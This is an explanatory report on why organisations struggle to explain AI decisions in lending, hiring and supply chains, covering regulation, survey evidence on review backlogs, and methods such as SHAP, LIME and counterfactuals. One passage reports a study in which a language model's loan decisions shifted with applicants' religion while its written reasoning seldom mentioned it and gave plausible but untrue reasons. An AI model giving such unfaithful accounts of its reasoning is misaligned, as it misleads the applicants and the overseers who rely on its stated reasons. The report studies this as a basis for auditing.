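# Why organisations cannot always explain the AI decisions they deploy in credit, hiring and supply chains

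## What it means for an organisation to explain an AI decision

Banks, employers and manufacturers use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make or inform decisions that staff once made, such as whether to lend, whom to interview and how much stock to order. Most of these systems learn from past data instead of following rules written by people, and many come from outside suppliers. An organisation can therefore act on thousands of these decisions a day even though no employee can give the reason for any particular one. Outsiders have begun to insist on reasons. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, reported in July that Canadian banks and insurers had under a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. The proof needed depends a good deal on who is asking for it.

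### One refusal, three questions

In an invented example, a self-employed plumber applies to a lender for $12,000 to buy a van. The lender's software sends her details to a model that the lender bought from another company, and the model returns a score of 612. The lender refuses everyone who scores below 640, so it sends her a refusal letter the same afternoon.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model, for US banks, as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. Each item of input data, such as the plumber's income, card balances or late payments, is an input feature. The output is a score, here an estimate of how likely she is to repay, expressed on a scale from 300 to 850. The company that built the model, called the vendor, fitted it to training data. These were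 records of two million old loans, each marked as repaid or defaulted, from which a computer worked out how much each feature should count. The lender is the deployer because it uses the model to make decisions, and it would still be the deployer if it had built the model itself. The lender also chose the threshold, the cut-off score of 640. Explaining the refusal therefore takes information from both the vendor, on why she scored 612, and the lender, on why it set the threshold at 640.

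The plumber wants an explanation she can use. "Your score was too low" doesn't help her, but "Your card balances stand at 85% of their limits, and at 50% you would have scored 645" gives her something to act on, or to dispute if the balances are wrong. The second answer is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ for the decision to change. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on AI in finance, suggests that counterfactuals may suit ordinary customers better than technical accounts. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) goes further, using credit scoring to argue that purely technical explanations leave the applicant with nothing to act on. Technical explanations can also mislead her, for example by reporting that income carries half the weight in the model overall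 when credit history decided her case.

The lender's risk manager must instead decide whether to trust the score of 612 and what to correct if it is wrong. This means checking whether self-employed people with scores near 612 default as often as the score implies, whether the training data contained any van loans, and whether a debt that the plumber cleared in the spring still shows as open. The first two questions concern thousands of borrowers, while the last concerns only the plumber.

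A regulator needs evidence from the lender that it can check: the data that went in, the version of the model, the score, the threshold in force that day and the reason given in the letter. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a fraud-blocking system, scoring about 4.2 million payments a day, in which different people also need different explanations. Compliance officers and regulators need tamper-evident logs from which they can reconstruct the decision to block a single payment. The analysts who review flagged payments need to see quickly which features drove the score, so that they can correct a wrong block.

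Research on how people explain things to each other suggests that one thorough answer would not serve all three. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews this research and finds that people ask why one thing happened *rather than* another, that they expect a few selected causes and hardly ever the complete list, and that explainers fit the answer to what the listener seems to believe already. The plumber compares her refusal with an approval. The risk manager may compare it with what an experienced loan officer would have decided, and the regulator with the approvals of similar applicants. Each comparison calls for different facts about the same 612. One person may also need more than one of these explanations, since *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews in which people took up the viewpoints of other roles at different times. For example, a risk manager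 who has to reply to the plumber's complaint also needs the explanation that the plumber needs.

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good, as *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes. A Vienna court held that she should receive at least the data behind the score, the mathematical formula and the concrete value attributed to her, according to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law. The Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, then ruled that such a customer must be able to understand which of her personal data were used in the decision and how. Its summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could help to tell her how far different data would have changed the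 result.

### Explaining, auditing and questioning

To explain a decision is to describe, in terms a person can follow, how particular inputs led to that particular result. A general description of how credit scoring works does not meet this definition, because it would be equally true of every applicant. The definition comes almost word for word from *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017). The paper also states that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases had different results or two different cases had the same result.

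Official bodies have not agreed on what it means to explain an AI decision, as the definitions collected by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues show. US regulators refer to how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, while the OECD asks whether the people affected can understand the outcome. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish explainability (why the model produced an output) from interpretability (how its inner workings produce it), and note that the US standards agency NIST uses the two words the other way round. Because the definitions differ, a vendor's promise of "explainable AI" is indefinite unless the contract says which one applies.

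An audit examines a system in use against a stated standard, with evidence that others can check. It need not explain any single decision. An auditor could confirm that the lender applied the 640 cutoff to everybody and kept proper logs without learning why the plumber got 612. Validation is narrower. People who did not build the system check that it works for its intended use, normally before anyone relies on it.

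To question a decision is to ask whether it should stand, with some prospect of changing it. For example, a plumber refused credit over an unpaid debt questions the decision when she writes that she has paid it. The Federal Reserve expects a similar process inside banks, which it calls "effective challenge", from people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get something changed. An explanation helps because it is hard to object to a decision without knowing the reason for it. But the plumber could receive a flawless explanation and still have nowhere to send her proof of payment.

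### Accuracy, disclosure and a good story

Suppose the vendor's model is a deep neural network, which passes the inputs through many layers of interacting numbers, and it identifies future defaulters better than the table of points the lender used before. The risk manager then has a decent reason to trust it on average, but the plumber still has no reason for the decision in her case. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that nobody can conclusively attribute the output of this kind of network to combinations of inputs. A model that is accurate across many cases can still be wrong about hers. The Federal Reserve also warns that a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it, as this lender might by using a model fitted to credit cards for van loans.

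Some scholars doubt that accurate but inexplicable models are as common as people say. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that a trade-off between accuracy and a fully comprehensible rule is mathematically provable, but say that choosing a more explainable model often sacrifices little accuracy. They also stress that the decision-maker chooses the model. If they are right, much of the opacity in lending results from lenders' choice of models. That matters for blame, but it doesn't help the staff who have to explain a decision to an applicant.

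Disclosure also fails to explain decisions when the published code leaves out the trained model that makes them. In January 2026 the social network X published the code that selects posts for its users' main feed. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that the documentation announced the removal of "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A trained model now predicted which posts would draw a reaction, replacing most of the rules programmers had written. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, noted that the release lacked the training data, the final model and apparently the weightings. Earlier published code had openly shown a preference for Elon Musk's posts. Any such preference would now be in the trained model, so reading the code would not reveal it.

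A vendor could give the lender ten thousand lines of code on the same terms, but the Court of Justice ruled in the Austrian case that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. Disclosure can still be useful. Cofone and Strandburg focus on what should be disclosed to whom, for instance error rates to the public and code only to regulators. Error rates would help an auditor a great deal, but they would not tell the plumber why she got 612.

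The most awkward case is a stated reason that sounds right but is false. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested large language models, programs that learn from text and can write out their reasoning before giving a decision. For lending, they made paired versions of 2,500 synthetic loan applications that differed in one attribute, compared the decisions within each pair, and checked whether the written reasoning cited that attribute. Adding one sentence about the applicant's religion changed some decisions by Claude Sonnet 4, a model released in 2025. In one published pair with identical finances, the written reasoning never mentions religion, but it describes the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

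Overall, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The effect is small and the applicants are not real. The researchers caution that an altered sentence may carry other signals, and that such a shift is a candidate for audit, not yet a finding of discrimination. But a lender that copied the model's stated reasons into its letters would sometimes give applicants a specific, fluent explanation that was untrue. Nobody could detect this from a single letter, because the evidence appears only when someone also runs the altered version of the application.

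Being able to explain a decision also does not make it fair. If the lender replaced the model with a rule refusing anyone who had lived at their address for less than three years, every clerk could explain the rule, but it would fall hardest on young renters and recent immigrants. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, similarly argues that bias often comes from broader social processes rather than the code, so a perfectly readable system can still produce discriminatory results.

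### The explanation gap

The explanation gap is the difference between the questions an organisation must answer about an AI decision and those its staff can answer. The gap can widen even when the model does not change, for example when a regulator starts asking a new question.

Explanations take time, so not every question warrants an answer. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that society tends to demand an explanation when the decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, when knowing about an error would be useful, and when there is reason to suspect one. The plumber's case meets all three conditions: she lost the loan, the lender could reopen the case, and the cleared debt looks wrong. Staff in many organisations seem poorly equipped to answer such questions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half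 of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because of third-party models.

To explain an AI decision, an organisation needs access to the system, records of the decision, a method for recovering the reasons, and people who are able and authorised to use them. A lender that lacks any one of these cannot explain its decision.

An organisation may be unable to explain a decision because it lacks access to the model. Suppose a lender has a plumber's file and a capable statistician, but the vendor sends back only a score. The statistician cannot rerun the application with lower card balances, so she cannot find out what would have raised the score to 640. The Federal Reserve notes that vendors may also withhold code, data and methodology, but the right to run test cases would be more useful than the code for finding out what would have raised the plumber's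 score.

An organisation may also be unable to explain a decision because it did not keep the necessary records. Suppose the vendor updates its model in November and the plumber complains about her score of 612 in December. The lender resubmits her details and gets 655, which is an approval. It stored the old score but not the model version or the credit data it received on the day of the original decision, so no one can reproduce the 612 and the regulator cannot check how it was produced.

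Staff who have access to a system and its records, but no method for explaining its decisions, have to guess the reason from the inputs and outputs. The experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues is a good reason to distrust such guesses, even when experienced people suggest something sensible, such as irregular income. Asking a language model for its own reason does not count as a method either. Staff can explain a score from a table of points by adding up the points, but a neural network needs something like feature attribution, which divides the output among the inputs after the fact and has its own limits.

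An organisation can have everything else it needs and still lack a person who can both understand a decision and change it. Suppose an analyst spots the cleared debt, removes it, reruns the model and gets 661. She has no authority to override the system's recommendation (change it before it takes effect) or to reopen a case afterwards. The credit director has that authority but cannot follow her analysis and trusts the vendor. The refusal therefore stands, even though the analyst has its cause recorded in a spreadsheet.

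The law requires reasons most directly in credit. A US lender must send a refused applicant an adverse action notice stating the reasons, and the Austrian ruling pushes European firms towards giving reasons too. Hiring law mostly tests group results, for example with the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that in US employment cases, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes a race or gender can be enough to shift the burden of explanation onto the decision-maker. An individual rejected candidate may never receive a reason.

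In supply chains, the firm itself is the main party asking for an explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of an investor who loses their own money and does not have to explain the strategy to anyone. A retailer whose forecasting system orders 9,000 umbrellas before a dry spring is in much the same position. A supplier may ask why next month's order has shrunk, but the retailer's own planner needs the answer most, because the planner has to decide whether to approve the order.

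## How deployment gets ahead of review

Before a retailer lets forecasting software order its umbrellas, someone ought to check that the forecasts are reliable enough, and check again when the software changes. This work, called review, includes validation, mostly before launch, and later monitoring and repeat checks. Review is also how staff get to know a system. An analyst who has spent three weeks trying to break a credit model can usually say something useful about an odd score. If systems go into use faster than staff can review them, the organisation acts on decisions that none of its employees has had a chance to understand. Most figures on this gap come from finance, where regulators ask firms about it.

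### What financial firms report

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey it has run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave. According to DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026), a trade press account of the October results, 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms. Of these, 105 completed the full survey, which had detailed questions about AI agents, systems that can take actions such as sending a message or starting a payment.

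Outside companies supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported. Among systems that firms rated highly material, the share was 53%, up from 35% in 2024. Materiality is a rating of impact, which can reflect how many customers a system affects and how far business decisions depend on it. A lender's main credit model would normally rate high, unlike a tool that tidies up meeting notes.

Firms report knowing much less about these purchases than about the systems they build. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of AI systems they had developed internally, but only 24% claimed it for third-party systems. 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. A vendor might state that it tested its model on a large set of past loans. That may well be true, and the contract may let the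 lender claim damages if it isn't, but neither the assurance nor the contract would help the lender's staff tell the plumber why she scored 612.

The number of systems also seems to be growing fast. Wraight notes that highly material systems fell from 16% of the total in 2024 to about 7% two years later, even though there were more of them. The total number of reported systems must therefore have at least doubled. Some of that growth comes from a bigger survey, but the number of respondents rose only by two-thirds, from 118 to 196, so the average respondent must also have reported more systems.

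The regulators caution that differences in respondents and survey scope limit how directly the years can be compared. This matters a good deal here because ten firms accounted for 43% of all reported systems, while almost half of firms had ten systems or fewer. If two of those ten firms had not taken part in the 2024 survey, the third-party share could have risen sharply without any firm changing suppliers. The difference between 77% and 24% is more reliable than the trend because both figures come from the same survey in the same year.

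Firms are also more likely to have AI rules than to monitor the systems they use. In the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but DIGIT reports that only around half had ongoing monitoring, and a similar share did periodic reviews. A validation report describes a system as it was when the validator tested it. Without monitoring, a lender whose model worked well in March might not notice that the model was rejecting far more self-employed applicants by November. Some firms without monitoring may use only tools that don't need it, such as note-taking software. The published percentages don't separate those firms from lenders with unmonitored credit models.

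The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on an international survey of 352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. Half of the firms said they used explainability methods, such as feature attribution, while 27% said they did not and 23% were unsure or said the question did not apply. On a separate question, 65% said they did not monitor their models for bias. Among the regulators, 79% rated explainability as important or critical to their objectives.

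Participation was voluntary, and the Cambridge researchers think that firms more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond. If so, the true share using explainability methods could be below half. But the sample contains a relatively high share of small institutions, and large banks may use these methods more often.

### What self-reported understanding can measure

In the previous UK survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 46% of firms reported only "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used, a share that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give as half, and 34% claimed "complete understanding". Comparing these results with the 2026 figures cannot show whether understanding has improved, because the 2024 question covered all of a firm's AI together, while the 2026 figures separate bought systems from those built in-house and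 refer to "deep knowledge".

It is also unclear what a firm that claimed complete understanding could do. In the 2024 survey, 81% of firms using AI employed some kind of explainability method, yet many of them did not claim to understand their systems completely. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think nobody can completely understand a deep neural network, so a firm that claimed to do so probably meant that it knew what the system was for and what data went into it.

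Answers like these measure the confidence of whoever filled in the form, who may be a head of data science and is unlikely to be the clerk who answers complaints. They are more useful for comparing two kinds of system within the same firms. Someone who rates their own models generously will probably rate the vendor's generously too, so optimism is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 77% and 24%, though pride in their own work might explain some of it.

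Vendors are less positive about the firms. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, just over half rated their financial clients' expertise in explainability tools as low or non-existent, and 7% rated it as high. These ratings may be biased, because vendors can make money from clients who need help. The vendors' clients are also not necessarily the firms that answered the other questions.

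A lender could test how well it can explain its decisions by giving complaints staff twenty refusals from last month and counting how many they explain correctly by the end of the day. This would give a better answer than a questionnaire, which can show that firms feel less sure about systems they buy, but not how many decisions they could explain. That number might be well above or below what they suppose.

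### How a backlog builds up

Suppose a retailer offers store credit, hires thousands of seasonal workers and orders its stock with forecasting software. Each quarter, 30 AI systems are new or have changed enough to need review, and its staff can review 20. After one quarter 10 systems are waiting, and after two years 80 are. This backlog can grow even if the reviewers meet their target every quarter and do excellent work.

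Vendor updates make things worse. A review covers the version that the reviewers tested, so an update that changes a system's behaviour can void it. If updates void 5 earlier reviews each quarter, the team has 35 jobs to do, completes 20 and falls behind by 15. After two years the backlog is 120. As a formula:

backlog = number of quarters × (arrivals + voided reviews − completed reviews)

Assuming that updates void a steady 5 reviews each quarter probably understates the retailer's backlog, because the number voided rises as the retailer reviews more systems. If it starts with 100 reviewed systems and updates void 5% of its valid reviews each quarter, the backlog after two years is about 139.

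A system that joins a queue of 120 waits six quarters if the team reviews systems in order. If the retailer lets systems run while they wait, a hiring tool could screen applicants for two Christmas seasons before anyone reviews it. If the team worked 25% faster, it would complete 25 reviews a quarter instead of 20, and the backlog would still grow by 10. To clear the 120 systems within a year, it would need to complete 65 reviews a quarter, 35 to keep up with new systems and 30 to reduce the backlog, which is more than three times its current capacity.

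These numbers suit a large organisation. The median firm in the 2024 UK survey had nine AI use cases and expected 21 within three years. A small team could review the additions, at about one each quarter. The large international banks in the survey already had a median of 49.

A backlog is also not necessarily dangerous. If 7% of the retailer's new systems were highly material, as in the UK figures, that would be only about two of the 30 that arrive each quarter. A sensible team would review the store-credit model first and the note-taking tools last, but it can only do so if it knows which systems exist and roughly what each one does.

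### Where the new systems come from

An organisation can start using an AI system without buying one. An employer may have used the same recruitment software for six years when the vendor adds a feature that ranks applicants, already switched on, in a routine release. The employer makes no new purchase that would trigger a review. In the 2024 survey, UK financial firms placed embedded or "hidden" models among the three risks they expected to increase most over the next three years. This was a forecast, and the firms would have struggled to count models that were hidden from them. But the Bank of England also found that third parties supplied 65% of the AI use cases in human resources, the highest share of any business area, so recruitment software is a reasonable place to look for such models.

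Software as a service, which runs on the vendor's own computers, makes such additions easier because the vendor can change the product without the customer installing anything. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) cover a June meeting of people from banks, technology companies and other organisations. They report that one of the consortium's workshops had surveyed its members' professional networks and found greater reliance on software as a service. An informal survey can't establish how widespread the practice is, but the finding is consistent with the rise in third-party systems.

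Staff also bring in AI themselves. A planner who is late with a forecast might paste sales figures into a chatbot and copy the answer into the order sheet. The order then looks like the planner's own decision. If the supplier asks about it six months later, the company has no record that a model was involved.

Evidence on unregistered use is patchy and often comes from companies with something to sell. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports on a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by the research firm FT Longitude with SAS and Microsoft. Of those surveyed, 92% said their institution had at least one large language model that staff had developed or were running outside formal governance. SAS sells risk software to banks and Microsoft sells AI, so both benefit commercially from alarming results about governance. A bank with 300 well-documented models and one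 forgotten pilot would also count towards the 92%. The finding suggests that most of these banks know of a model that their own rules failed to catch, but it doesn't show how many such models there are or whether any of them affects a customer.

Firms also adopt AI because they fear falling behind competitors. In the Cambridge survey, 56% of fintechs (technology-based financial firms) reported higher profits from AI, against 34% of traditional institutions, and a contributor from the World Economic Forum expects this difference to increase competition. The survey cannot show that AI caused the profits, but a bank's board may act without proof. Cost is not much of an obstacle, as 53% of the firms spent under $100,000 a year on AI. Gibson also reports that 63% of the banking leaders would be willing to use a black-box model, one whose reasoning they could barely see, if it performed better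 than an explainable one. Agreeing to this in a survey is easier than defending it to a regulator, so the figure is stronger evidence that such models appeal to banking leaders than that banks have used them.

### Why review does not speed up to match

A manager can subscribe to an AI service in an afternoon, but reviewing it takes people who understand both the technology and the business, and banks struggle to find them. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025, where participants discussed what was slowing their adoption of AI. One possible reason risk teams took so long was a shortage of AI skills.

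The method of review is itself slow. Validators traditionally try to understand how a model's inputs lead to its outputs, which is manageable when the model is a table of points. Several roundtable participants thought this approach would not be sustainable as agents and generative AI became more common, and wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring what systems do. Firms discussing obstacles to AI with their regulator have some incentive to argue for lighter review, but their complaint is fair for neural networks.

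Many newer products also contain several models. Members of the Bank of England's consortium recommended testing both the whole system and its individual elements, because suppliers can update one model independently of the others. For example, a recruitment assistant with four components, each updated twice a year, would have eight updates a year. If each update requires a test of the component and another of the whole assistant, reviewers would have to run sixteen tests a year for a single product on their list.

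Sorting systems by risk should save time, as it did for the retailer. But according to the consortium's workshop on explainability, banks often classify generative AI systems as high risk under the UK's model risk principles, which can make it hard to keep controls in proportion. A tool that summarises complaints may then get much the same scrutiny as one that helps decide them, and the same few reviewers have to check both.

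Hiring more reviewers helps, although added work can take up the extra capacity. Firms at a model risk roundtable reported that headcount had risen significantly as they documented and managed more models under the same UK principles, according to a summary by the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025). Validating AI outputs took a lot of resources, and teams were still unclear about who should do the testing.

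The roundtable also heard continuing debate over what counts as a model, and over firms' incentives to classify systems as models or not. A team with an eighteen-month review queue has an incentive to decide that a ranking feature is a software setting, because that shortens the queue without anyone reviewing the feature.

Vendors can also hold up the process. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables said that contract negotiations took longer because AI providers were not always familiar with the compliance requirements of regulated firms. This gives reviewers some time to assess new purchases, but it doesn't delay features that vendors add under existing contracts.

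### Where firms hold back

The UK results are also good evidence of restraint. In the full survey, 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, but only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy, which can start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time. Far more used agents to support decisions (80%) or act within predefined rules (46%), and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. DIGIT reports that, even counting plans for the coming year, at most 9% expected agents to handle sensitive work such as making trades, starting payments or signing off decisions about customers.

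Review appears to be part of the reason. Participants in the roundtables said that the caution of banks' and insurers' risk teams might be delaying deployment, and they disagreed about whether that much caution was necessary. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's report, participants in workshops with supervisors and financial institutions also described a notably low appetite for using generative or agentic AI in high-stakes cases. So the retailer that lets all 120 systems run while they wait is a poor model of how banks treat their most visible projects. Some of the systems in a real bank's backlog would not have been switched on yet.

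This caution may not be enough for the regulator. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers have warned that the FCA is ready to act on failings it has detected in how more than 200 financial companies use AI. But lawyers have their own reasons to warn clients about enforcement, and their warnings don't mean the FCA will issue fines.

Limiting a system's autonomy also does not guarantee that anyone can explain its decisions. The plumber's refusal took only a score and a threshold, with no agent involved. In the 2024 survey, 55% of AI use cases involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Keeping a person in charge of the final decision does not necessarily help either. A loan officer who accepts a recommendation to refuse is responsible for the refusal, but if the system gave her only a score, she knows no more than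 the plumber about why it was 612.

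## What explanation methods reveal about a model, and what they miss

If the vendor lets the loan officer test its model as often as she likes, she can lower the card balances or lengthen the credit history in the plumber's application and see how the score changes. After-the-fact explanation methods automate this testing and turn the results into a short list of reasons or a suggested change. These are often useful, but two methods can produce different lists for the same refusal, sometimes without either being wrong.

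### Why there may be no single list of reasons

A hypothetical model estimates an applicant's risk of default from two facts, whether she has high debt and whether she has a short credit history. The estimated risk is 5% with neither, 10% with high debt alone, 15% with a short credit history alone, and 40% with both. The lender refuses an applicant who has both, and she asks which was the main reason.

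High debt alone adds 5 percentage points to the risk and a short history alone adds 10, but together they add 35. The other 20 points come from the combination, and the model does not assign them to either factor. Ranking the two reasons requires a rule for dividing those 20 points, and different rules can produce different rankings.

The problem would disappear if the risk with both factors were 20%. Debt would then add 5 percentage points and history 10 for every applicant, as in a simple points table. Lenders favour neural networks and gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, partly because these models can pick up the effects of combinations that such a table misses. A model with 20 features has 190 possible pairs, plus all the larger combinations.

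### Shapley values and the choice of comparison

The best-known rule for feature attribution comes from a 1953 game theory paper by Lloyd Shapley. An analyst takes a comparison applicant who has neither problem and changes her record to match the refused applicant's, one feature at a time. If debt changes first, the risk rises from 5% to 10%, so debt gets 5 points and history gets the remaining 30. If history changes first, it gets 10 points and debt gets 25. The average over the two orders is 15 points for debt and 20 for history, which add up to the full difference of 35.

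For any number of features, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the number of points that feature i receives, and n is the number of features. S is a group of features that have already changed, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the model's output after those changes. The sum covers every group that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly that group comes before i. With two features, it is always one half.

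The result depends on the comparison applicant:

| Comparison applicant | Her risk | Difference to explain | Points for debt | Points for history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 5% | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Short history only | 15% | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| High debt only | 10% | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The model and the refused applicant are the same in both rows, but history is the main reason in the first row and not a reason in the second. Both rows are correct because the first compares her with someone who has no problems, and the second with someone whose history is just as short. A planner who wants to know why the system ordered 9,000 umbrellas also has to choose a comparison. Compared with last spring, the reason might be a new discount, but compared with last week it might be the weather forecast.

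In more realistic credit data, the leading reason for a refusal can also depend on who the applicant is compared with. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant first with 50 people who had narrowly passed, and then with the 50 people who had narrowly passed and whom the model grouped most closely with that applicant. The leading reason differed between the two comparisons for 32% of refused applicants.

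In one case, the applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of the available credit. Compared with the first group, late payments contributed 1.87 units to the difference in score and credit use contributed −0.07. Compared with the second group, in which everyone had paid late at some point, late payments contributed 0.61 and credit use 1.14. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large. When they replaced the model with the true risk formula, which is only possible in a simulation, the leading reason stayed the same for 93.2% of applicants. The choice of comparison group therefore mattered much more than the model's errors.

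Anyone computing Shapley values must also decide what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out two common options:

v(S) = average of f(applicant's values for S, other people's values for the rest)

v(S) = average of f over people who share the applicant's values for S

The first option can create impossible records, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years of credit history. The second avoids them, but it can give points to a feature that the model never uses. If renters tend to have short histories, learning that someone rents raises their expected risk even when the model ignores renting. The two options give the same result only when the features are independent of each other, which is rare in credit data.

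Using SHAP, a popular method for computing Shapley values, requires both choices. A lender that reports "SHAP values" without saying which comparison it used leaves out a choice that could reverse the ranking.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one applicant. It creates many altered copies of her record, gets the model's output for each, and gives the copies most like the original the most weight. It then looks for the simple formula g that minimises:

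Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the model's output for an altered copy z, π(z) is the weight of that copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty for using many features. The formula g has the form w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ and so on, and the weights w are the explanation.

The debt and history example has only four possible records. If all four count equally and there is no penalty, the best fit gives debt 15 and history 20, the same as the first Shapley calculation. Suppose instead that a record one change away from the applicant's gets a quarter of the weight of her own, and a record two changes away gets a sixteenth. Debt then gets 21 and history 26. These add up to 47, although removing both problems would lower her risk by only 35 points. LIME describes how the model reacts to changes near the applicant, and the person running it decides how quickly the weights fall as records differ more from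 hers.

LIME usually creates its altered copies of an application at random, so two runs can explain the same decision differently. It also needs many test queries, which a vendor that returns one score per application may not allow.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation avoids dividing the 20 points. It looks for the record x′ that is closest to the applicant's record x and would have passed:

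minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ threshold

If the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 20%, the applicant could pass by paying down her debt, which would bring her risk to 15%, or by building a longer credit history, which would bring it to 10%. The distance measure determines which option she is told about, but she can act quickly only on the debt. If the threshold were 12%, paying down the debt would no longer be enough.

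People may also read more into a counterfactual than it supports. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her credit and sends a letter advising her to reach $14,000, so she plans to save $5,000 a year for two years. She is assuming that the advice will still hold when she is 34, and that saving more than $14,000 would not hurt her chances. Either assumption can be false if the model is complex, and she could not tell this from the letter.

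Günther and colleagues propose adding a card that states when the advice holds. In their example, from a small decision tree trained on German credit data, the advice is to open a savings account and build up 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this works as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Few applicants would guess that condition, so advice with the card is clearly better than advice alone. But somebody has to work out the limits for each explanation, which is much easier for a small tree than for a neural network.

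### When explanations disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then ran six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on models trained on four datasets. One dataset described 1,000 German loan applicants using 20 features, and another described criminal defendants using seven.

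For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced negatively correlated rankings, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data. The researchers also showed people pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

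Four of the six methods measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each input, and some of the most consistent disagreement was among these four. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90. An analyst who uses only those two may therefore see less disagreement than the study's main finding suggests, but the image result does not show how closely they would agree on her loan data.

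*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reproduced the disagreement on the defendant data but attributed it mainly to methods measuring different effects against different baselines, not to some explanations being worse. Sarpong and Commey make a similar argument. The debt and history example supports this view, since every row of the table is correct. But knowing this only helps a lender whose staff know which effect and baseline their software uses, and given the 86% figure, many probably would not.

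Explanations can also vary when the same method is used throughout. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, applied SHAP to pairs of models that made the same predictions, using 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons. In 35.4% of comparisons, the two models' feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Rankings mostly agreed between models of the same type but often differed between tree-based and linear models. This is not necessarily a fault in SHAP, because two models can reach the same refusal in different ways. But it means that the reasons given to an applicant can depend on which type of model the lender bought.

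The way a lender stores its data can affect how a model's decisions are explained. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) kept the model fixed and replaced exact ages with age bands. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but in 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the set-up, the SHAP values changed greatly while the prediction stayed the same. LIME's explanations changed less with the bands, but they were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent when Patel reran the method.

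The highest-ranked reasons for a model's decision may be more reliable than those in the middle. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared models of credit card default in Taiwan and found that the strongest and weakest features kept fairly stable rankings, while the rankings of those in between varied more. The finding comes from only one dataset, but it justifies caution about the third or fourth reason on an adverse action notice.

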